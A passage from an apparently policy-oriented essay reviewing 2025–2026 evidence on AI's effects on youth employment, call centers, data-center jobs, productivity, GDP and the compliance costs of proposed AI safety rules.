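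The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks users bring to its model Claude, and on whether they hand a task over or work through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where users tend to work alongside the model. The second pattern is weaker in the newer usage data.

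The comparison group is the main weakness. Many exposed jobs are graduate jobs, but no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce in which more than 35% have degrees. The raw comparison is therefore partly between office work and manual work, which could have diverged for other reasons. The paper tests several of these by adjusting for them:

| Adjustment | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed | Approximate 95% range |
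|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education may explain half, and once the researchers adjust for it, they can no longer confidently rule out that the remaining gap is zero. If the pandemic damaged students' skills, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But AI is especially good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's own effect.

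Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them has since fallen about 30 points relative to other jobs, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom, which doesn't explain the other 17. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample has few very small firms, which may be hiring some of the young people larger firms turn away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their figures early indicators and say the figures don't estimate AI's causal effect.

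### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

If AI is why firms hire fewer young people, the firms that use it should have cut back most. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because Denmark's statistical office can link surveys to official records of each worker's pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and accounting. They then compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

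The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

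Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces. The decline therefore did not come from the firms that had adopted AI, which is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the drop in hiring.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks by themselves. That limits what the study can show about 2026, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, because much of the American gap had already opened by 2024 and Denmark had a similar decline. A better explanation is that AI could reduce hiring at firms that haven't adopted it. A manager who expects to buy an AI system next year may leave a junior position empty this year, and a firm may lose customers to a competitor that uses AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss both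 effects. The two groups are also hard to separate, because about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work.

### Occupations, graduates and wages

The Budget Lab at Yale University studies whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% while nurses rise from 5% to 7%, the occupational mix has changed by 2 percentage points, because 2% of workers would have to switch back to restore it. In an article for Brookings, the lab's researchers described the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. Their 2025 report found the mix changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. In the Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan writes that by June 2026 the lab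 still saw no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. He adds that an International Labor Organization review that month found that large-scale displacement was limited.

This is consistent with the ADP study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total. And if software firms keep their older programmers but stop recruiting younger ones, the number of programmers may barely change for several years.

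Another approach is to follow graduates instead of occupations, which also captures people who never found a job in their field. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rates each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its recent graduates held before generative AI spread. The Census Bureau's September edition of the paper reports that the most exposed new graduates had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the loss came from a shift into lower-paying sectors. Using earlier jobs keeps AI's own effects from distorting the ratings, but they still can't separate AI from anything else that hit the same majors, such as the technology layoffs that 2023 computer science graduates faced at the same time as ChatGPT.

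The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates. The share of them working in jobs that do not require a degree has risen slightly over three years, but is still lower than it was for people who graduated after the 2008 recession.

AI might also lower pay without removing jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. They estimate that real wage growth fell 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and they found no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer young people in exposed jobs and little difference in base pay. The results may differ partly because occupational averages combine all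 ages and ADP's base salaries exclude bonuses. But the Apollo paper's largest effect, a 24.3% decline, is for service workers, who mostly do not work at a computer. That makes it more likely that something other than AI explains some of the result, such as the end of the pandemic's unusual wage rises.

Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, reports that men's employment grew faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. This could become important because women are on average more exposed to AI, but a difference in growth rates alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

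American payrolls, Danish records and the graduate data provide good evidence that young people are having more trouble entering occupations exposed to AI. The evidence that AI is the main cause is much weaker. AI probably accounts for part of the American gap, because the pattern by type of use is hard to explain otherwise, but the Danish result is a serious reason to doubt that AI explains the whole 19%.

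### Call centers

Customer support is one of the occupations where AI should affect employment first, since a chatbot can answer many routine questions by itself. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that global headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

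The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Revelio also compares call-center employment with other office work in middle-income countries. The two used to grow at about the same rate, but after ChatGPT's release call-center employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office employment would not explain this difference, but a new preference among Western companies for keeping their call centers at home might, so the comparison does not prove that chatbots are responsible.

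The Philippines, one of the world's largest providers of call-center work, reports the opposite trend. According to The Straits Times, its contact-center and business-process companies added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The figure comes from a trade group, the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, whose announcement Ayeng (2026) covered in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. The group has a reason to reassure foreign clients and the government, but nothing suggests that it invented the growth.

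Both trends can hold because work can move between countries while the total shrinks. In a hypothetical group of 100 call-center workers, 60 are in rich countries and 40 are in the Philippines and similar places. If the rich countries lose nine workers and the others gain three, total employment falls 6% even though employment in the poorer countries grows 7.5%. AI may encourage this move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Fortune also reports Torsten Slok's argument that cheaper calls will raise demand for them. That would fit the longer trend, since Fortune reports that Philippine call-center jobs nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025.

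The two sources also measure different things. Revelio builds its headcounts largely from online professional profiles and compares late 2023 with 2026. The Philippine figure covers one calendar year and includes back-office work such as accounting and health administration. The two still conflict somewhat, because Revelio describes employment as generally stalled or falling in middle-income countries. The Philippines may be an exception, or its back offices may be growing faster than its call centers.

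Job growth in Philippine outsourcing may not last. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the country's wider outsourcing association cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, so the low end would be a small decline. Ammachchi argues that revenue growth is increasingly outpacing employment growth because providers rely more on automation. In his figures, the gap widens only in the forecast for 2026. Revenue grew 1 percentage point faster than employment in 2023 and 0.6 points faster in 2025, and is forecast to grow 1.7 points faster in 2026.

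He also describes a practice that can hide job losses. Philippine employers may place workers on "floating status" for up to six months, suspending their work without formally ending their employment. The American company TTEC has allegedly done this to at least 1,500 call-center workers, some of whom said a client had canceled its contract. If companies still count these people as employees, the official total overstates how many people have work.

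Punongbayan warns against reading too much into industry totals, since a company can remove some jobs while adding others, and might have hired even more people without automation. The same caution applies when totals fall. Employment in Jamaica's outsourcing industry dropped by a third in two years, to about 40,000. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry's association attributed the downturn to low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers. The industry has a motive to avoid blaming a technology that might make it obsolete, but a hurricane did hit the island in October 2025.

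In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call center workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay rises by 7 to 13%. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So AI could destroy few jobs on balance and still leave many of these workers poorer.

### Jobs in data centers

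Supporters of rapid AI development often point to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which the models run. Industry studies like the one behind Flynn's figure of 5.5 million jobs count three groups: people who work in the industry, people who work for its suppliers, and people whose jobs depend on what the first two groups spend, such as waiters in a nearby restaurant. In a 2025 study for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, PwC attributed 4.7 million American jobs in 2023 to the industry, but only about 600,000 of them were in the industry itself.

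The wider total is also a gross figure. It includes electricians who would otherwise have worked on houses or factories, as most would have during a shortage of electricians. A data center adds to national employment mainly by hiring people who would otherwise have had no job. It may still raise wages in the building trades, even if the number of jobs does not change.

A data center employs most of its workers during construction. Legislative auditors in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot center employs about 50 people full time once it is open, roughly half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak.

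Those construction jobs are often well paid. If an average of 1,000 people work on a site for a year and a half, together they do 1,500 years of work, which would take the 50 permanent employees thirty years. But a region keeps the construction jobs only as long as companies keep building there, so a strict limit on how much computing companies may use would eliminate some of those jobs.

### What happened to the bank tellers

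In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, Vice President Vance used bank tellers as a reassuring example about jobs. He recalled the prediction that cash machines would put tellers out of work. He said America instead had more tellers than when the machine was invented, and they were doing slightly different and more productive work.

The story comes largely from the economist James Bessen, and it is sound for the period he studied. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from about 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by more than 40%, helped by laws that let them expand across state lines. The two changes almost cancel out (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), and for decades the total number of tellers in the country did not collapse.

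The number of bank tellers later fell by roughly two-fifths, from a peak of about 600,000 shortly before the 2008 financial crisis to about 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects further decline. Whether banks still employ more tellers than when the cash machine appeared depends on which year in the machine's early history one starts from.

The difference lies in how much of the teller's job each technology replaced. Cash machines dispensed money, but customers still needed a branch for most other things, and because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them. Online and mobile banking let customers avoid branches altogether, so banks closed branches and cut teller jobs. The teller example shows that automation can leave employment intact for a generation, but that this may not last once a later technology takes over the rest of the work.

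Call centers may be following a similar course, but faster. A chatbot that suggests answers to a worker resembles the cash machine, because the company still needs the worker and may win more business by offering cheaper support. An AI agent that handles the whole complaint resembles mobile banking. Studies of chatbots that suggest answers mostly found faster work and little job loss, but those findings are poor evidence about the newer AI agents.

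### What this means for safety rules

If the benefits-first position requires a net gain in jobs, the industry has not shown one. The gains cited by supporters of that position count jobs created without subtracting jobs lost, and the best-measured change so far is that young people are finding it harder to enter some careers. Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that the mass unemployment some AI executives predicted has not happened either. That is a good reason not to adopt emergency measures to protect employment, but it has little bearing on whether developers should have to report a dangerous accident.

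Cochrane's case for reacting in real time also looks weaker, even for employment, where it should be strongest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap for young workers in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and they needed private payroll records to see it clearly. The government's monthly household survey includes too few young people in each occupation to measure the gap reliably. An official watching the unemployment rate would have had no clear signal to react to.

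People who want guardrails now should be equally careful about using job losses as an argument. A developer could meet all the usual safety requirements, such as audits, incident reporting and safeguards against helping people build weapons, and still release a model that can do the work of junior accountants. These requirements wouldn't help graduates who can't get hired at accounting firms. Labor policy addresses that problem more directly, through unemployment insurance, subsidies for hiring beginners or the paid apprenticeships that Punongbayan recommends for the Philippines.

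The exception is a limit on development, which would slow job losses along with AI's other effects. It would be a poorly targeted employment policy, since it would also hold back construction jobs at data centers and the uses of AI that help workers. Disclosure rules could serve both safety and employment policy with fewer drawbacks. Much of what economists know about whether AI replaces people or assists them comes from usage data that Anthropic publishes voluntarily, and a law could require every large developer to publish the same data.

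Employment research also takes too long to be the basis for deciding when safety rules should begin. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, and the latest edition of their paper appeared in March 2026. By the time a government had evidence of that quality on how one generation of models affected jobs, companies would already be selling a later one.

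## What the evidence shows about productivity and prosperity

AI could make a country richer without adding jobs if existing workers produced more per hour. Productivity, or output per hour worked, largely determines how fast living standards can rise over decades. The weak evidence on jobs therefore doesn't settle whether AI has delivered the gains that the benefits-first position relies on.

Researchers have measured large time savings on single tasks, but much of that gain can be lost before it reaches households. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts 30% from the time an accountant needs for tasks that fill a quarter of her week, saving 7.5% of her hours. If she spends a third of the saved time checking the AI's work, the net saving is 5%. Her firm gains only if it has enough clients to fill that time, or if it cuts her hours. If workers like her produce a tenth of national output,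 the gain to the country is about 0.5% of output, and households benefit only if firms raise pay, lower prices or pay out profits.

### Support agents and software developers

The best-known workplace study followed 5,179 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The 2023 version of their paper, *Generative AI at Work*, found that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little, as the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes. The assistant's suggestions were probably based on the best agents' habits and spread them to the others.

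A similar tool did less for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in the company's customer service department. AI improved agents' conversations with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. Whether Alibaba gained anything depends on how it measures output.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers were given 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. People's own estimates of the time they save are therefore poor evidence, which weakens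 the many surveys that depend on them.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR, the research organization that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that these ten now finished tasks 18% faster with AI and that the newcomers were 4% faster, though both margins of error include zero. The true gains are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. This reluctance to work without AI is itself some evidence that the tools help. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it no longer trusts this design.

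Gains at the AI companies look much larger. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under his models, coding agents still more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The research institute Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, so they warrant some caution. AI developers are also unusually good at using AI, so their results may not apply to other businesses, such as insurance companies.

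### Trials of AI tutors

Education is a useful test because schools can measure what students learn, even though that learning never appears in quarterly output. In three trials reported in 2026, students were given AI tutors in very different ways, and the results varied widely.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 classrooms used Google's AI tutor in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked with the tutor in pairs, and an outside organization wrote the tests. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which Google equates with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most.

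*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy's online lessons, which included an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. The study found small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Students rarely used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor works for a keen student who wants one, but "most students don't use it that way."

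The third trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026), compared sections of the same courses at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

| Trial | How students got the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations | Where a student from the 50th percentile would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
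| Tennessee | As an option within online practice | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | About the 53rd |
| US university | Built into some sections of a course | −0.37 | About the 36th |

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results on supervised exams, so AI does not always fail at universities. The instructors built tools for their own courses, and several of these withheld the final answer or made students explain their reasoning. As in Sierra Leone, where teachers decided what the AI was for, this suggests that the teacher makes the difference. But the trials also differ in the students' age, the subject and the measure of success, so they can't prove it. They do show that buying AI doesn't guarantee better results.

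### From workers to firms

A company can lose the time its workers save with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. These increases don't necessarily cancel the gains, because review may have taken little time to begin with. If review takes 5% of a team's time and that share doubles, the team loses another 5%, which a 20% gain elsewhere would cover.

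*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that a 10% improvement in one task may not produce a similar gain for the firm if the bottleneck is elsewhere. For example, a drug company that analyzes its data in a day instead of a month still has to wait for the patients in its trial.

Most firms also use AI lightly. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69% of businesses used AI but most executives saw no effect on productivity yet. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found widespread but shallow use at American firms. Executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived, much as with METR's developers. The gains came mainly from innovation and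 higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

### National productivity

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Quarterly growth varies a good deal, so the 3.6% figure alone is not enough to show that the long-promised boom has arrived, though a supporter of waiting could present it that way.

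That is close to the recent trend. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson calculates that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. If this lasted for ten years, output per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. Growth would still be slower than from 1995 to 2004, when computers and the internet spread and productivity grew by nearly 3% a year.

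The improvement began months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still tiny, so AI can't have started it, or at least not alone. Syverson points to a rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic as another possible cause. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the pickup mostly reflects earlier factors and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far.

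If AI were responsible for much of the growth, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson finds such a relationship, but it is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, where productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, although he admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is risky. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends have been fairly consistent over time, which suggests that much of the difference has other causes.

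Brynjolfsson thinks AI's effect on productivity is already visible. In February, when the government cut its estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, he argued that if fewer people produced the same output, each of them produced more (Fortune, 2026). But the revision removed about 400,000 jobs from a workforce of roughly 160 million, so it can raise the productivity estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. In the same article, Torsten Slok of Apollo sees no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation.

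Official figures may also understate AI's contribution for years. When a company pays staff to redesign its work around AI, statisticians count their hours but not the lasting value of the new way of working, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, this uncounted investment raises the company's output, and measured productivity overstates the improvement. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson, who helped develop the idea, writes that the first phase can last well over a decade. The theory is plausible, but it makes claims about AI hard to disprove, because weak figures are consistent both with AI doing little and with its effects not yet showing up in the data.

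AI probably adds something to American productivity by now, given the evidence from software. Nobody has shown that it adds much.

### Data-center spending and GDP

The figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, look more favorable. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to the AI build-out. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that even in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%.

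Much of that money leaves the country. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and buys $7.5 billion of the equipment abroad, statisticians add $10 billion to GDP as investment and subtract $7.5 billion as imports, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the same 75% import share in a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock-market boom, which lets shareholders spend more, brings the effect to 0.6%.

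Slok's estimate is much higher. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), he calls AI-related investment a leading driver of recent growth. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two estimates treat imports. Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted, which supports Furman's lower figure.

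Even the higher figure would not measure a benefit to users. A data center under construction adds the same amount to GDP whether it later helps chemists find drugs or stands half empty. Building it also takes workers and materials from other projects. Furman reports that construction of commercial buildings, factories and the like, excluding data centers and power, fell 13% in a year after adjusting for costs. Home building is shrinking too, though high interest rates are partly to blame. Prices for computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, were rising at a rate of 13.1% (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*), so for now some people who never use AI are paying more because of the boom.

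Companies are spending roughly $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment because they expect customers to pay for the results. The companies' financial accounts provide some evidence of whether customers will.

### Revenue, profits and share prices

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier. But after an operating profit in the second quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), which reports these figures from a securities filing, also gives a net loss of $23.3 billion. The operating loss is a better guide to the business, because most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

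Revenue is the better evidence of usefulness. Customers who pay $17 billion in three months presumably expect at least that much value, though some are still experimenting and may cancel. Selling below cost also makes a product look like a better bargain than it is, because investors cover part of the cost, but Anthropic's operating loss was only about 3% of revenue, so this subsidy was small. The larger doubt is whether sales will keep growing fast enough for the company to afford its commitments. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and quarterly growth had just slowed from 144% to 47%.

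Investors became more doubtful in the fall. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in October, when Meta's stock plunged because the company was spending more cash than it took in. On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, 2026). Reuters cites worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

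A falling share price is weak evidence that AI is useless. Shares reflect expected profits, and profits can disappear because competition makes a useful product cheap. Investors in the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s lost fortunes, but the public still benefited from the cables. By the same reasoning, the earlier boom in AI shares did not show that AI benefited the public. If the build-out stopped and the share gains vanished, Furman's model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, well short of a recession.

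### Who receives the gains

American workers have gained little from recent growth. Baker calculates that total wages rose 4.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.6% after inflation. Total compensation, which includes benefits such as health insurance, rose 0.9%, less than half as much as output per hour. AI may not be the cause, since inflation was high during the Iran war and one year is a short period. But the figures don't support the idea that AI has already made most workers better off.

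Shareholders have done much better. According to Furman, seven companies tied to the AI build-out account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all stocks, so most of this wealth went to people who were already wealthy. Such gains are unlikely to win the industry much public consent.

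Past innovations give a reason for optimism that consumers will get much of the value AI creates. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices. Consumers may already be benefiting in this way from cheap and free chatbots. Still, Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and the whole economy, and a few companies that control the best models might keep more.

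### Benefits that output statistics miss

Some of AI's best results barely register in GDP, which counts what people pay for. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, as a recent sign that AI is speeding up research. Anyone can read the proof for free. If engineers use it in twenty years to design a better aircraft, statisticians will count the aircraft in GDP but won't be able to tell how much of its value came from the proof.

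GDP can also miss the benefits of security work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are free components that other programs use. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took experts 20 person-years. If such a proof prevents a break-in, GDP may even be lower than it would have been, because statisticians count the cleanup after an attack as output.

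Economists can estimate some of this missing value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a free service. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson found in 2025 that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP. Answers to hypothetical questions are not very reliable, but the true figure is clearly above zero, and both AI and its user base have grown since.

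Supporters of waiting are right that productivity figures alone are too harsh a test of AI's benefits, because they leave some of those benefits out. Official output figures also leave out harms, such as the risk that a model's abilities create for people who never bought it. A fair assessment should include both the uncounted benefits and the uncounted risks.

### Forecasts and the pace of adoption

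In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of small gains. He concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cut the cost of that work by about 14.4%, the whole economy would become 0.66% more productive over the decade (0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066).

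National statistics can't yet refute Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.1% a year, but its assumptions are outdated. He based the cost savings on experiments with the first chatbots, and AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI affected 40% of work, firms used it for half of that, and it cut costs there by 25%, the same formula would give a gain of 5% over ten years. That is about half a percentage point a year, which Ryan Bourne estimates most economists would call a big effect. The formula also leaves out new inventions and scientific discoveries.

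Other forecasts vary widely. The Canadian bank BMO reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labor. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.8 points a year in output per hour, but they lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. The company would benefit from a high estimate, so the reduction is more credible than the original figure.

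Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast people and organizations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Electricity is the classic precedent for slow adoption. Factories began installing electric motors in the late 1800s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors.

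The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An AI that good could redesign a company's procedures, write the software to connect its systems and train its staff, so it would do much of the work that made electrification slow. It could not eliminate construction times, clinical trials or customers' distrust. The evidence so far fits the view of Kapoor and his colleagues better, because AI's abilities have improved quickly while most firms use it lightly. But almost all of that evidence comes from AI systems that needed people to reorganize companies around them.

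On either view, productivity is as poor a signal as employment for when safety rules should begin. If adoption is slow, national gains may come many years after AI becomes capable of serious harm. If AI transforms the economy within two or three years, the gains and the most dangerous models will arrive at nearly the same time, and a government that waits for the statistics will have almost no time to write the rules.

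## What new rules would cost

The second premise of the benefits-first position is that safety rules adopted now would reduce or delay AI's economic gains. Rules can do this in four ways. Compliance costs are what a developer spends to meet a rule, mostly on staff time. Delay keeps a finished product off the market. Deterred entry means some companies never start, because the rule makes the business too expensive or too uncertain. Lost innovation means existing companies stop trying things they would otherwise have tried. Deterred entry and lost innovation are the hardest to measure because they involve products that were never made, but over decades they can cost far more than compliance.

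A duty to report accidents and a licence before release differ on all four:

| Cost | Duty to report accidents | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Staff time to investigate an accident and notify the authority | Tests, documents and negotiations for every model |
| Delay | None before release | As long as the review takes |
| Deterred entry | Very little | Possibly a lot, since a new company must pay its staff for months before it can sell anything |
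| Lost innovation | Little, though companies may avoid experiments that could embarrass them | More, since developers may prefer designs that reviewers already know how to test |

The premise is therefore close to false for a reporting requirement and probably true for a slow licensing process. The size of the costs depends on each rule's details, and the available estimates vary widely in quality.

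### Estimates of compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The group, which favors strict rules, used the most demanding draft of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need an outside evaluation, extensive documentation, and five extra employees paid San Francisco salaries for at least three months. It estimated the cost at €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model. The final act differs from that draft, and the group was arguing that the costs were negligible. Still, for the largest models, compliance would reach 1% of the investment only if the true cost were about fourteen times the estimate.

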